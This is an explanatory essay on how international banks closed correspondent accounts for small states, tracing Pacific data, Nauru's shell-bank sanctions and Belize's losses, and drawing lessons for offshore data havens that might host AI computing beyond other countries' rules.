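# Bank withdrawal from small island states and its lessons for offshore data havens

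## How an island pays for imports, and why foreign banks leave

Correspondent banking lets a bank make payments in countries where it has no branch. A bank abroad, called the correspondent, holds an account for the first bank, called the respondent, and makes payments from it on the respondent's instructions. Small island states depend on these accounts for nearly all the money that crosses their borders, including payments for imports, tourists' spending, aid, and the wages that migrants send home. Since about 2011, international banks have closed a large share of the accounts they held for Pacific and Caribbean banks, and a few islands have hardly any left.

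Bank withdrawal could affect data havens, which are places that offer to host computers or data beyond the reach of other countries' rules. A small state might make that offer to companies that want to train or run AI systems without the oversight they would meet elsewhere. The state where the computers stand is the host state, and the company that owns or runs them is the operator, which might be incorporated and hold its bank accounts in another country. Nearly all the processors, cooling equipment and generator fuel would come from abroad, and foreign suppliers want to be paid in dollars or another major currency. The effect of bank withdrawal would depend on how many of those payments relied on the host state's banks. If most did, a few foreign banks could stop a data haven by closing a few accounts, even if no government passed a law against it.

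### One payment for diesel

Suppose a fuel importer on an island with its own currency owes US$500,000 to a supplier in Singapore. Banks ordinarily make such a payment by exchanging messages, then crediting and debiting the accounts they hold for one another, as *Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean* (Alleyne, Bouhga-Hagbe and colleagues, 2017), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, describes.

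1. The importer asks its island bank to pay. The bank checks the importer's identity, the invoice and the supplier's name, then takes the equivalent of $500,000, plus a fee, out of the importer's local-currency account.
2. The island bank sends a payment message to its correspondent in New York, usually over SWIFT, the messaging network that carries most international bank payments. The message is only an instruction. The dollars are already in New York, in the island bank's account, which holds $3 million.
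3. The correspondent runs its own checks on the parties and on whether the payment fits the island bank's usual business. If it finds nothing wrong, it cuts the island bank's balance from $3 million to $2.5 million.
4. The correspondent passes the $500,000 to the supplier's bank. If that bank also keeps an account with the correspondent, the correspondent simply raises its balance. Otherwise the money goes through the American interbank payment system or through a further bank.
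5. The supplier's bank makes its checks and adds $500,000 to the supplier's account. The supplier releases the cargo.

Banks settle the payment for diesel by exchanging messages and adjusting balances, without moving cash to or from the island. The importer's deposit and the island bank's dollar balance in New York fall, and the supplier's balance in Singapore rises. The island bank then has to replenish its New York balance with dollars from hotel bills, export earnings, remittances and aid, which arrive through the same account. An island bank that loses its only dollar correspondent therefore can't receive dollars or make payments in them.

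Every bank in the chain can refuse a payment. Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, a speech for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), points out that each bank must check separately for sanctions and money laundering, and that a problem found late means undoing the steps already taken. If one payment is refused, the importer can send more documents or try another bank. If the correspondent closes the island bank's account, foreign payments stop for all of that bank's customers unless it has another account to use. According to the World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024), finding and engaging a replacement takes six to nine months.

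A bank that loses a correspondent account may have a second correspondent it can use. If it belongs to a large foreign group, it can use its parent's accounts. Alleyne and colleagues found that foreign-owned branches and subsidiaries in the Caribbean did not seem to have suffered at all. A bank may also send payments through another respondent's account, which bankers call nesting. Correspondents discourage nesting and often forbid it because it puts another bank between them and the payer.

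A country that adopts a foreign currency still needs a correspondent bank. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau use the US dollar, and Nauru, Kiribati and Tuvalu use the Australian dollar. Their banks need an account abroad because an importer in Majuro, the Marshallese capital, cannot use local banknotes to settle an invoice in Singapore.

### Why correspondents close accounts

A correspondent earns a fee on each payment and some income from the balance the respondent leaves with it. Some of its costs also rise with the number of payments, but it has to review the respondent's ownership and controls, keep the file current, tune the monitoring software and look into alerts whether the account carries five thousand payments a year or half a million. In large markets, a bank can recover these fixed costs by selling the respondent other services. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent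 Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) notes that small countries offer fewer chances to do this.

The following calculation is illustrative. None of its figures comes from a real bank.

| One small island bank's account, per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fees: 4,800 payments at $20 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Income on an average balance of $2 million, at 2% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Processing: 4,800 payments at $4 | −$19,200 | −$19,200 |
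| Compliance work on the account | −$80,000 | −$130,000 |
| Profit or loss | $36,800 | −$13,200 |

The island bank does nothing different between the two columns, but its correspondent spends $50,000 more on checks, or $10.42 more per payment. For a respondent that sends 100,000 payments a year, the same increase would be 50 cents a payment, too little to justify closing the account. At the higher cost, this small account would need 5,625 payments a year to break even, about 17 per cent more than it has. This makes it attractive to pool several islands' payments, which is an idea behind the World Bank's rescue project for the Pacific.

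The correspondent could instead raise its price, by $2.75 a payment to cover the loss or by $10.42 to restore the old profit. Many correspondents did raise prices. A 2016 IMF survey, which Alleyne and colleagues report, found higher fees for at least some banks in every Caribbean jurisdiction it covered, and fees in the Eastern Caribbean's currency union sometimes doubled or tripled. So many correspondents left anyway most likely because they feared fines. For example, a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a $100 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000 a year, as much as the extra compliance work in the table. That average understates the deterrent, because the account at its original profit would need some 2,700 years to earn back one such fine. A manager who compares the fine with the profit may well decide that no fee is worth the trouble.

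The correspondent seldom knows the people behind the payments, which makes the risk hard to judge. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has said that a correspondent need not vet its respondent's customers one by one. Yet the Pacific Islands Forum's *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (2023) records that the US Treasury and Australia's financial-crime regulator still warn about payments from customers the correspondent cannot see. These warnings give a cautious bank reason to do more than the FATF requires.

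Correspondents also consider what business a respondent bank's customers are in, and can withdraw services or close the respondent's account because of it. Some island banks have dropped clients to stay acceptable to their correspondents. In the IMF survey, the Bahamas, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago all reported that services to gambling businesses had suffered. An island bank could similarly keep its correspondent but have to turn away a data haven's operator.

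A correspondent bank has a reason to keep serving a country's banks, however, if its own corporate clients sell to that country or buy from it. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that countries with stronger economic growth and growing trade lost fewer correspondents between 2012 and 2018. Banks have less of this incentive to stay in Tuvalu, where few large companies do much business.

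Officials often call all such withdrawals de-risking, but the term strictly means ending or restricting service to a class of customers or countries instead of judging each customer's risk. Under the FATF's definition, the bank does this to avoid risk rather than manage it. In an early example, American banks closed the accounts of so many money-transfer businesses after the attacks of September 2001 that federal regulators issued a joint statement in March 2005. The regulators blamed the closures partly on a mistaken belief that all such businesses carried the same unacceptably high risk. A bank that examines one island account and closes it because it loses money has not de-risked in this sense, although the customer loses the account either way.

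There is still dispute over how much of the retreat comes from compliance and how much from lack of profit. Alleyne and colleagues report that the reason banks cite most is compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. *Challenges in Correspondent Banking in the Small States of the Pacific* (Alwazir, Jamaludin and colleagues, 2017) lists weak compliance amid high remittance volumes among the main drivers in that region. Rice and von Peter's statistical analysis also points to compliance. Countries with high perceived corruption and a long record of deficient controls lost the most correspondents, and offshore financial centres lost 11 percentage points more than other places, even after adjusting for population. In most versions of the analysis, the size of a country's market made little difference to its rate of loss.

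By contrast, the World Bank wrote in September 2025 that withdrawals from the Pacific had more to do with economies of scale than with compliance. It cited a 2023 diagnostic that its staff and consultants compiled for the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's intergovernmental organisation. In the diagnostic, however, they described the causes as intertwined and suggested only that business strategy "may" be the dominant one for small jurisdictions. A survey by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, gives the commercial explanation better support. Rice and von Peter report that about 40 per cent of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships, about a third had left unprofitable relationships, and about 22 per cent had ended some over compliance and reputation.

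These percentages don't clearly separate unprofitability from due diligence as reasons for withdrawal. The survey's category for unprofitable relationships includes those that due diligence had made unprofitable, so the loss in the table above could go under either heading. That loss comes from a fixed compliance cost combined with low volumes, and can't be attributed to either alone. The finding that market size hardly matters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns percentages. A country that goes from forty correspondents to twenty loses the same share as one that goes from two to one, but only the second is in danger.

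The dispute matters in practice because if weak controls were the whole problem, an island could keep its banking links by reforming its laws. The World Bank considers better compliance necessary but not sufficient, since no reform would give Tuvalu the payment volume of a large economy. A big computing operator would bring the volume that island banks lack, but if it came to escape other countries' rules, it would also give foreign banks a new compliance concern.

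The FATF contributes to bank withdrawal indirectly. It publishes forty recommendations on what governments must require of banks and other businesses, and since 2012 it has told countries to match the strictness of the rules to the risk. Assessors grade each country on these recommendations and on eleven measures of whether its system works in practice. In the Pacific, the assessors usually come from a regional partner, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering. A country with serious gaps may go on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for countries under increased monitoring, which have agreed to fix the gaps by a deadline. The "black list" is for countries the FATF considers high-risk. For these, the FATF asks other governments to make their banks apply extra scrutiny or, in the worst cases, countermeasures. The FATF does not close accounts itself, but countries it has repeatedly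 named as high-risk have lost more correspondents than others. A poor grade does not necessarily mean that a country has much crime. None of the six Pacific countries assessed between 2018 and 2023 scored above "moderate" on supervision, yet the Australian regulator judged the laundering risk of remittances to the islands to be low.

### How many links have gone

The Pacific is usually said to have lost about 60 per cent of its active correspondents between 2011 and 2022, against about 30 per cent worldwide. Both figures come from SWIFT's records. The BIS's *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data* defines active correspondents as banks that have sent or received at least one payment message in the year. They are counted separately for each corridor, which is a pair of countries in one direction. If banks in country A can send payments to three banks in country B, A has three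 active correspondents there. A global bank that serves ten corridors is counted ten times, so the figures measure links between banks and countries and are a poor guide to how many separate banks have left the business.

Earlier counts show smaller falls mainly because they end sooner. The ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018), a news item on FSB figures, reports a worldwide decline of 15.5 per cent from 2011 to the end of 2017, and 23 per cent for dollar business alone. Rice and von Peter report a fall of 20 per cent by 2018, when the number of corridors in use had dropped from 10,800 to 9,800. *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* reports a fall of about 30 per cent by 2022, and of 4 per cent in that year alone.

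No count as thorough seems to have followed the 2022 data, which completed the series that the BIS and SWIFT had promised to the FSB. The chart in Smets's speech of October 2025 still ended in 2022. The World Bank (2024) used the same 60 and 30 per cent when it announced its Pacific project, and it repeated the Pacific figure a year later, so neither statement is a new count. Trade Treasury Payments, a trade publication, puts the worldwide fall to 2022 closer to a quarter and says that it slowed in 2024 and 2025. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls the region's remaining links "unsustainably low" but gives no new number. Komai (2026), in *ADB, partners move to safeguard Pacific access to global banking*, reports that Emma Veve of the Asian Development Bank said in May 2026 that the Pacific had fewer banks than ten years before. Veve was speaking of banks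 that operate in the islands, which is a different count.

Worldwide, the number of payments grew by 61 per cent between 2011 and 2022 and their value by 37 per cent, even though the number of links carrying them fell. The island figures, which the Pacific Islands Forum took from the BIS data, vary far more.

| Change from 2011 to 2022 | Active correspondents | Number of payments | Value of payments |
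|---|---|---|---|
| Cook Islands | −71% | +9% | −87% |
| Fiji | −66% | +43% | +61% |
| Kiribati | −41% | +68% | +13,298% |
| Papua New Guinea | −56% | +126% | −26% |
| Samoa | −52% | +39% | +278% |
| Tonga | −49% | +28% | −33% |
| Tuvalu | −50% | +30% | +91% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |

Every country in the table lost at least two-fifths of its correspondents, and every one sent or received more payments at the end than at the start. The total value of those payments rose in some countries and fell in others. The figure for Kiribati is so large that a few enormous transfers, or a change in which payments went over SWIFT, probably explain it better than trade does. The rising number of payments does not necessarily reflect more business either, because Rice and von Peter could not tell how much of the global growth came from more business and how much from longer chains, in which one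 purchase generates several messages.

An importer needs a working link in the right currency, and the percentage of correspondents lost doesn't show whether one remains. SWIFT does not publish the number of correspondents for each country. When the World Bank's team sent Pacific authorities a questionnaire to fill the gap, three replied, none with specific data on their links. Fiji lost two-thirds of its correspondents but seemed to be under little pressure, partly because most of its banks are large foreign ones. Tonga lost a smaller share, about half, but two of its small banks lost their US dollar accounts. Across the region, US dollar and euro links have suffered most and Australian dollar links less, which is a problem for anyone who buys computer hardware.

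### Whose bank pays

The route of the diesel payment suggests dividing a data haven's costs first by whether the payment passes through the island's banks. If an operator with an account in New York or Singapore buys processors from a foreign manufacturer and has them shipped to the island, the money moves between two foreign banks. The purchase would go through even if the island's banks had lost every correspondent.

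If a data haven's operator buys power from the island's electricity company, its payments have to come in through the local bank's correspondent bank, and the company's payments for diesel and spare parts have to go out through it. The operator also needs a way to bring in money for wages, rent and licence fees. It could avoid some of these transfers by ordering its own fuel from abroad and running its own generators, but it would have to build a small power station.

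A data haven operator with a foreign account would depend on the bank that holds it, which also faces fines and can close the account. An island bank may lose its correspondent because the island is small or because of some other customer, but the operator would lose its account because of its own conduct. The size of the host state's economy would hardly affect the bank's decision.

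## Nauru, 1999 to 2008: a state cut off for licensing shell banks

Nauru is a coral island of 21 square kilometres in the central Pacific, with about 10,000 inhabitants. In November 1999 four large banks stopped handling US dollar payments involving Nauru because its government licensed banks that existed only on paper and kept no records of their customers. Over the next four years the FATF and the US Treasury added their own measures, and Nauru gave up the shell bank business. It is the clearest case of a state losing dollar payments because of what it allowed foreigners to do under its laws.

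### What Nauru sold

Nauru had once been rich from mining phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. By the early 1990s, the trust fund that held the royalties was worth an estimated $800 million. By 2000 it had fallen to roughly $130 million, according to *The Billion-Dollar Shack*, a *New York Times Magazine* article (Hitt, 2000). A financial adviser in London had embezzled $60 million, a fraudulent investment scheme had taken another $30 million, and the government had been the chief backer of a failed musical about Leonardo da Vinci. The phosphate was nearly gone, and mining had left almost 80 per cent of the island uninhabitable. Nauru could still issue passports and bank licences, which only a sovereign state can do, and it sold both.

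The licences were for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere and no regulated parent. Under the terms described in *Transactions Involving Nauru*, an advisory that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network sent to banks in July 2000, the licensed banks did not have to identify their customers, keep records of transactions or report suspicious ones. Money laundering was not a crime in Nauru, and the secrecy laws were strong. The New Zealand Herald reported that investigators could not demand to know who owned a bank. Nauru also barred these banks from dealing with its residents or in Australian dollars, the island's currency, so they had no local business. Their only home was a wooden building of about 1,000 square feet, according to the Treasury in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal.

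Nauru probably had well below 400 banks in business at any one time. The usual figure of 400 is the number of licences it had granted by 2000. *Money Laundering, Global Financial Instability, and Tax Havens in the Pacific Islands* (van Fossen, 2003) gives 288 registered banks for about 1999. The US government could confirm the names of only 161, and Nauru counted 139 when it cancelled the licences in 2003.

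Nauru earned little from the shell banks. The Herald gives the licence fee as US$4,000, and President Bernard Dowiyogo told Hitt that a renewal cost $1,000 a year. Hitt puts the yearly total at about half a million dollars. This would match van Fossen's estimate that the offshore centre supplied 2 per cent of government revenue in 1999, if total revenue was around $25 million. The fees were flat, so a bank paid the same even if it moved billions.

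Shell banks could move dollars because ordinary banks opened correspondent accounts for them. Hitt describes how two banks in Moscow passed money to Sinex, a shell bank owned by a group of Russians, which had a correspondent account at the Commercial Bank of San Francisco. Sinex then paid several front companies with accounts at the Bank of New York, and they sent the money to offshore accounts elsewhere. An American bank clerk could see money arriving from Sinex but not whose it was, and an investigator who went to Sinex for its records would have found none. The couple in New York who ran the front companies, one of them a vice president of the Bank of New York, moved about $7 billion in three years. A bank with a Nauruan licence handled half of it, though the money did not need to go to the island.

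### The 70 billion dollars

Viktor Melnikov, deputy chairman of Russia's central bank, supplied the figure that made Nauru notorious. In October 1999 he told the *Washington Post* that $70 billion had gone from Russian banks to accounts of Nauru-chartered banks in 1998, "primarily to evade taxes", in the words of Scoop's *Smallest States Accused Of Mafia Drug Cartels*, a New Zealand news report. The *Post* ran the story on its front page on 28 October. A year later Hitt wrote that Russian criminals had laundered the whole $70 billion, a much stronger claim than tax evasion.

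Melnikov told Virkunen, who reports the exchange in *CAPITAL FLEES RUSSIA AT THE RATE OF US$1 BILLION A MONTH*, that the $70 billion was a year's turnover, which makes the figure far less dramatic. If the same $10 passes through an account ten times, the turnover is $100, although the account never held more than $10. The central bank did not believe that the sum had left Russia for good, and could not trace where it went next. In Virkunen's account, Melnikov also described transfers out of Nauru's banks, whereas the *Post* story described transfers into them.

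The total is implausible as a net loss in any case. Van Fossen notes that Russia's exports for the year came to $74 billion, and Virkunen cites a central bank estimate that a little over $1 billion left the country illegally each month. Aleksandr Pochinok, a parliamentary specialist on banking, said that about $10 billion a month flowed through Nauru accounts, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A NEW FINANCIAL HUB* (1999). That makes $120 billion a year, far more than Russia's export earnings, so it too can only be turnover. Both men had a reason to prefer a large number, since Pochinok was arguing for tighter control of correspondent banking and Melnikov's figure came up in a debate on a law to stop the capital drain.

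There is better evidence that some of Nauru's banks handled illegal money. The Bank of New York vice president pleaded guilty to money-laundering charges. A Moscow court convicted the former president and four employees of Cassaf, another Nauru-registered bank, of illegally moving $300 million out of Russia. The court amnestied them at once, and the prosecutors' laundering charges did not lead to convictions. These sums are large, but they are a small fraction of the total that newspapers repeated for years.

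### Four banks act before any government

On 17 November 1999, twenty days after the *Post* story, the Bank of New York, Republic National Bank of New York, Deutsche Bank and its new subsidiary Bankers Trust suspended all dollar transactions with Nauru, Palau and Vanuatu. No law required this, and the FATF had not yet published a blacklist. Van Fossen writes that these banks had never done this to any country before. The Bank of New York was then at the centre of the Russian scandal, and Republic had been under suspicion over its own Russian business. Tom Bayer, who promoted Vanuatu's offshore centre, concluded that the banks needed to be seen to act and had picked small, distant countries where they did no substantial business. Bayer had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because cutting off Nauru cost a New York bank almost nothing.

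The ban covered the whole country, whoever was paying. It could affect a Nauruan importer paying an invoice in US dollars but might not affect a shell bank, because many of the offshore companies and banks kept their accounts in the major financial centres. Van Fossen therefore expected it to have little effect on them. Hitt overstated the ban's severity by comparing it to a gunboat blockade and calling the sanctions on Nauru arguably harsher than those on Iraq. Four banks had stopped handling one currency, and an islander buying from Australia could pay in Australian dollars. In Vanuatu, under the same ban, ANZ reported some impact and Westpac did not.

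How long the ban lasted depended partly on how governments responded. Vanuatu sent a delegation to the United States in January 2000 with files on its laws and bank supervision, and agreed to outside inspections. The four banks dropped their ban, but some of the other correspondents they had told to stop dealing with Vanuatu kept refusing for more than a year and a half. Nauru's president at the time of the ban, René Harris, hung up on the *Post*'s reporter. His successor, Dowiyogo, wrote to the US Treasury that Nauru could not reform its offshore sector until the United States paid it at least $10 million, about twenty years' income from the licences, and the Treasury refused.

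### The FATF list and its countermeasures

The FATF put Nauru on its list of "non-cooperative countries and territories" in June 2000, seven months after the banks had acted. The list, a forerunner of today's black list, had fifteen names, including the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands and Niue. The FATF asked its members to have their banks pay special attention to transactions with these places. Powerful allies could keep a country off the list, but Nauru didn't have an embassy in Washington. Van Fossen recounts newspaper reports from the time that France had lobbied for Monaco and that Canada had persuaded the FATF to drop Antigua and Barbuda, Belize and St Lucia.

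FinCEN followed with an advisory in July. It asked American banks to give enhanced scrutiny to every payment connected with Nauru, but not to curtail legitimate business. The two instructions were hard to follow together, because extra checks can easily cost a correspondent bank more than it earns from a small island's account.

The FATF then threatened countermeasures unless Nauru changed its laws by the end of September 2001. Nauru passed an anti-money-laundering act on 28 August, but the act did not cover the offshore banks, which were the FATF's main concern. The FATF gave Nauru two more months, then called for countermeasures on 5 December, the first time it had done so against any country. Nauru amended the act the next day. The FATF still found it inadequate because Nauru had no proper system for licensing and supervising its banks.

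By 2003, 27 FATF members had responded to the call by tightening identity checks on Nauruan clients, requiring more reporting of payments, and warning businesses outside finance about the risk. In Britain, HM Treasury (2001) told all companies that any transaction with Nauru carried a significant risk. As the American authorities described them, none of these measures ordered banks to refuse payments. They made dealing with Nauru expensive and embarrassing, and left banks to decide whether to stop.

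### A ban on shell banks wherever they are licensed

The first outright legal prohibition was Section 313 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed in October 2001. It requires American financial institutions to close any correspondent account they provide to a foreign shell bank, and to take reasonable steps to ensure that other foreign banks don't pass shell banks' payments through their accounts. The section doesn't mention Nauru, and in January 2002 FinCEN supplemented *Transactions Involving Nauru* to remind banks that it covered every shell bank with a Nauruan licence.

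Section 313 was much better targeted than the private ban of 1999. An owner whose only problem was Nauru's reputation could get around the ban by buying a licence elsewhere, such as in Niue, which sold them for $5,000. The trade had moved before. Jim Leach, who chaired the banking committee of the US House of Representatives, spoke of dubious operators migrating from the Caribbean to the South Pacific, and Hitt thought that Switzerland's retreat from strict secrecy had created new demand for places like Nauru. Where Nauru's licensees went would have been hard to track, because their owners were secret. Under section 313, a licence from another country did not help. To keep an American account, the bank needed a real office or a regulated parent, and either would have brought the supervision its owner was paying to avoid.

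A data haven's operator could re-register its company elsewhere almost as easily as a shell bank's owner could, but it would also have to ship its hardware and find another power supply. A measure against the host state alone would therefore hurt the operator more than it hurt the owners of Nauru's banks, provided the operator depended on the host state's banks.

### Section 311 and a rule that never took effect

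Section 311 of the same act allowed the Treasury to act against a particular country, bank or type of transaction. The procedure has two stages. In the first, the Treasury consults the State Department and the attorney general and makes a finding that the target is a "primary money laundering concern", which does not itself prohibit anything. For a country, the Treasury considers factors such as the quality of bank supervision, corruption, any special advantages for non-residents, and whether the volume of transactions is out of proportion to the economy.

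In the second stage the Treasury chooses among five "special measures". Four of them require American institutions to collect information:

1. records and reports of transactions with the target;
2. the identity of the people who really own accounts connected with it;
3. the identity of customers who use "payable-through" accounts, which let a foreign bank's customers pay directly through an American bank;
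4. the identity of customers whose payments pass through correspondent accounts.

The fifth measure allows the Treasury to prohibit or set conditions on correspondent accounts involving the target. The Treasury can impose the first four measures by order, but an order lapses after 120 days unless a regulation replaces it. The fifth requires a regulation, so the Treasury must first publish a proposal and invite comments.

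Nauru and Ukraine were the first countries the Treasury named, in December 2002. It cited Nauru's bank secrecy, sale of licences and continuing lack of supervision, according to FinCEN's *Withdrawal of Notice of the Finding of the Republic of Nauru* (2008). Ukraine passed new laws, and the Treasury withdrew its finding against that country after about four months. The Treasury proposed the fifth measure against Nauru on 17 April 2003.

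The proposal would have barred American institutions from holding correspondent accounts for any bank licensed by Nauru except the Bank of Nauru, which served as both the central bank and the local bank for residents, and was apparently the only bank with premises on the island. American banks would also have had to close another foreign bank's account if they knew it was serving a Nauruan shell bank, but they would not have had to investigate. The Treasury expected little disruption. It saw no meaningful legitimate international business in Nauru and wrote in the Federal Register that most dealings with American institutions "have or should already have ceased" because of section 313.

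The Treasury never made the rule final, so the fifth measure never became binding. But *USA Patriot Act* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that American banks obeyed proposals under section 311 as soon as the Treasury announced them. One foreign bank lost about 80 per cent of its business after a proposal alone. A lawyer for another told the GAO that a long wait for the final rule could leave a bank too weak to challenge it in court.

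The auditors interviewed officials and bankers in Ukraine, Latvia, Macau and Hong Kong, where the banks had real customers to lose. The proposal probably changed little for Nauru, because Section 313 already covered its shell banks. The proposal mainly extended the prohibition to futures brokers and mutual funds, few of which were likely to have had Nauruan accounts.

### Nauru gives way

In June 2003 a new Nauruan government met the FATF and announced that it had revoked 139 offshore licences, keeping only the central bank's, according to *Nauru revokes 139 offshore banking licenses* (2003) by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. The announcement came three years and seven months after the four banks' ban. A 2004 act ended offshore licences permanently by letting them expire without renewal. Nauru also made money laundering a crime and required banks to report suspicious transactions.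 Outsiders were slow to trust the change, and the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2004) reported growing concern in June that the bankrupt state would start selling licences and passports again.

The measures came off more slowly than they had gone on.

| Measure | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF non-cooperative list | June 2000 | October 2005 | 5 years 4 months |
| FinCEN advisory | July 2000 | 2008 | About 8 years |
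| FATF countermeasures | December 2001 | October 2004 | 2 years 10 months |
| Section 311 finding | December 2002 | April 2008 | 5 years 4 months |
| Proposed section 311 rule | April 2003 | April 2008 | 5 years |

The Treasury took two and a half years longer than the FATF to clear Nauru, and FinCEN's *Withdrawal of the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Against the Republic of Nauru* (2008) cites no reform after 2005 that would explain the delay. The delay seems to have been mostly bureaucratic. In February 2008 GAO found three section 311 proposals that had been open for between 44 and 60 months. Senior officials in one Treasury office learned this only when the auditors told them. They thought FinCEN was responsible for closing the cases, while FinCEN's staff thought the decision should be made at a higher level. The only comment the Treasury received on the proposed Nauru rule was a letter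 from Nauru, which arrived after the deadline.

Few people outside Nauru lost money while the decision was pending, whereas a large country's banks would have had lawyers and American business partners pressing for one. A small host state could have the same difficulty getting a measure lifted after changing its laws, especially if the foreign operator had already left.

### An island without a bank

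Nauruans lost their own bank while these measures were in force, but accounts differ on when. RNZ's *Nauru to get first bank since 2006* (2013) dates the closure of the Bank of Nauru to 2006 and the cash economy to 2004. When an Australian bank came to the island in 2015, it said Nauru had been without banking for 15 years, which would put the loss around 2000. Both could be right if the Bank of Nauru stopped providing a usable service years before it formally closed.

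The state's insolvency explains the Bank of Nauru's trouble better than the four banks' dollar ban does, even if the trouble began in 2000, within months of the ban. The Bank of Nauru was the central bank of a government that had run through most of its savings and was borrowing heavily. By 2003 the island had only intermittent electricity, water and telephone service. RNZ's *Nauru gets Australian bank branch* (2015) also places the old bank's collapse when the economy was plummeting. The American measures did not cover the Bank of Nauru, which had premises and so was not a shell bank, and the Treasury had exempted it from the proposed rule. Losing the offshore banks did not affect residents either, because those banks had never been allowed to serve them.

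Sanctions may still have made a replacement bank harder to find. In one country GAO studied, American banks stayed away even after the Treasury withdrew its proposal against a local bank. But Nauru waited almost ten years for one after leaving the FATF's list, and seven after the Treasury cleared it, which suggests the island was simply an unattractive place to open a bank.

The negotiations with Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, a regional Australian lender, support the same conclusion. In October 2013 the bank and the government planned a community bank with local shareholders, and the government offered to underwrite the share issue. Islands Business' *Banking woes continue to plague Nauru* reports that Bendigo sent a team to assess the island, then dropped the plan because of unspecified "uncertainties". It offered a smaller agency instead. RNZ's *After 15 years without, a bank branch is to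 open on Nauru* (2015) describes the agreement, under which the government provided the infrastructure and underwrote the running costs.

The agency opened in June 2015. Within two years it had more than 8,500 accounts, on an island of about 10,000 people, and held over $50 million, according to Bendigo and Adelaide Bank's *Nauruans celebrate two years of safe secure banking*. Employers could pay wages into accounts again. Bendigo later decided to leave as well, and Nauru and Australia addressed banking in a treaty.

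## Belize, 2013 to 2018: most banking links lost, then partly replaced

Belize is on the Central American mainland, but it depends on correspondent banks as the islands do. Like Nauru, it sold companies and financial licences to foreigners who had no business in the country. Its banks lost 83 per cent of their correspondent relationships between 2013 and 2016, according to the IMF's *Belize Selected Issues Paper* (Chow and El Khoury, 2018). Unlike Nauru, Belize had exporters, importers and hotels with regular foreign payments to make, and economists recorded what happened to these businesses.

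### Two banks leave

Most of the accounts were with two banks. Bank of America served eight of Belize's ten banks, and Commerzbank, a large German bank, served seven. According to *Belize Selected Issues* (Bouhga-Hagbe, Kovtun and colleagues, 2016), Bank of America ended seven of its eight relationships between April and December 2015, while Commerzbank dropped four offshore banks in August and September 2015 and three domestic banks on 4 April 2016. The 2017 *Belize Selected Issues* (Okwuokei, van Selm and colleagues) puts the closures at over two thirds of all accounts between April 2015 and February 2016.

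Only one of the ten banks lost nothing. It was a subsidiary of Canada's Bank of Nova Scotia, and in June 2016 it still had accounts with Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and HSBC. A new state-owned bank had no correspondent to lose. Bank of America thus dropped every Belizean customer except the one with a large Canadian parent, which suggests that it was judging the banks and not just the country. The largest bank, which was locally owned and held 22 per cent of the banking system's assets, lost all its correspondents and went four months without any. The central bank lost two of its five because it gave them too little business. (The IMF's 2016 paper says three.)

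The central bank counted the domestic banks' accounts by currency:

| Currency | June 2013 | June 2015 | June 2016 | May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 14 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Pound sterling | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Euro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Canadian dollar | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 26 | 6 | 14 |

The 83 per cent figure probably comes from this count, which fell from 37 to 6. A bank that held accounts in four currencies with Commerzbank seems to be counted four times, so the percentage overstates how many separate banks left.

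According to the IMF papers, most of the lost accounts were in US dollars. By the count for domestic banks, only 10 of the 31 lost accounts were in dollars, and dollar accounts fell by a smaller share than sterling or euro accounts. Losing dollar accounts did more harm because the dollar carried 95 per cent of the value of correspondent payments in 2015, and only four dollar accounts were left to handle those payments.

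Legal reform did not prevent the closures. *Assessing the Impact of the De-risking on Remittances and Trade Finance in Belize* (Vasquez, 2017), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that the FATF's Caribbean partner called for countermeasures against Belize in November 2013. Belize passed the laws the partner body wanted, and the body ended its special monitoring in May 2015. Bank of America had already closed its first Belizean accounts on 30 April that year.

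### Why the offshore banks did worst

Belize's five offshore banks took deposits from non-residents. They lost about 80 per cent of their correspondent accounts, roughly the same share as the domestic banks, but had fewer ways to recover. All but one had relied entirely on Bank of America and Commerzbank. Their assets fell from about US$790 million at the end of 2014 to US$560 million in March 2016.

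Their customers were also harder to defend to a new correspondent. Belize had about 60,000 active offshore companies. Until 2017 these companies could issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, and the local agents who set them up did not always know who owned them. The government also licensed foreign-exchange dealers, insurers and securities traders that had no office in Belize, which made them almost impossible to inspect. Before the closures, correspondents kept asking Belizean banks who was behind particular accounts, and the banks had trouble finding out. Bouhga-Hagbe and colleagues suggest that this burden helped drive the correspondents away. The offshore sector brought the government about US$7 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of GDP.

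The correspondent banks earned little from their business with Belize. Bouhga-Hagbe and colleagues estimate that each relationship brought in about US$80,000 a year. They assumed 10,000 wire transfers a month at $20 each, or $2.4 million a year, divided among 30 relationships. An income of $80,000 was too small to cover the risk of a large fine, but one or two correspondents could earn enough if they handled all of Belize's payments.

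### How payments continued

The central bank sent other banks' payments through its own correspondent accounts and moved staff from bank supervision to check the payments. It then lost one of those accounts. By August 2016 it was only clearing cheques for the affected banks, and it stopped doing that in 2017.

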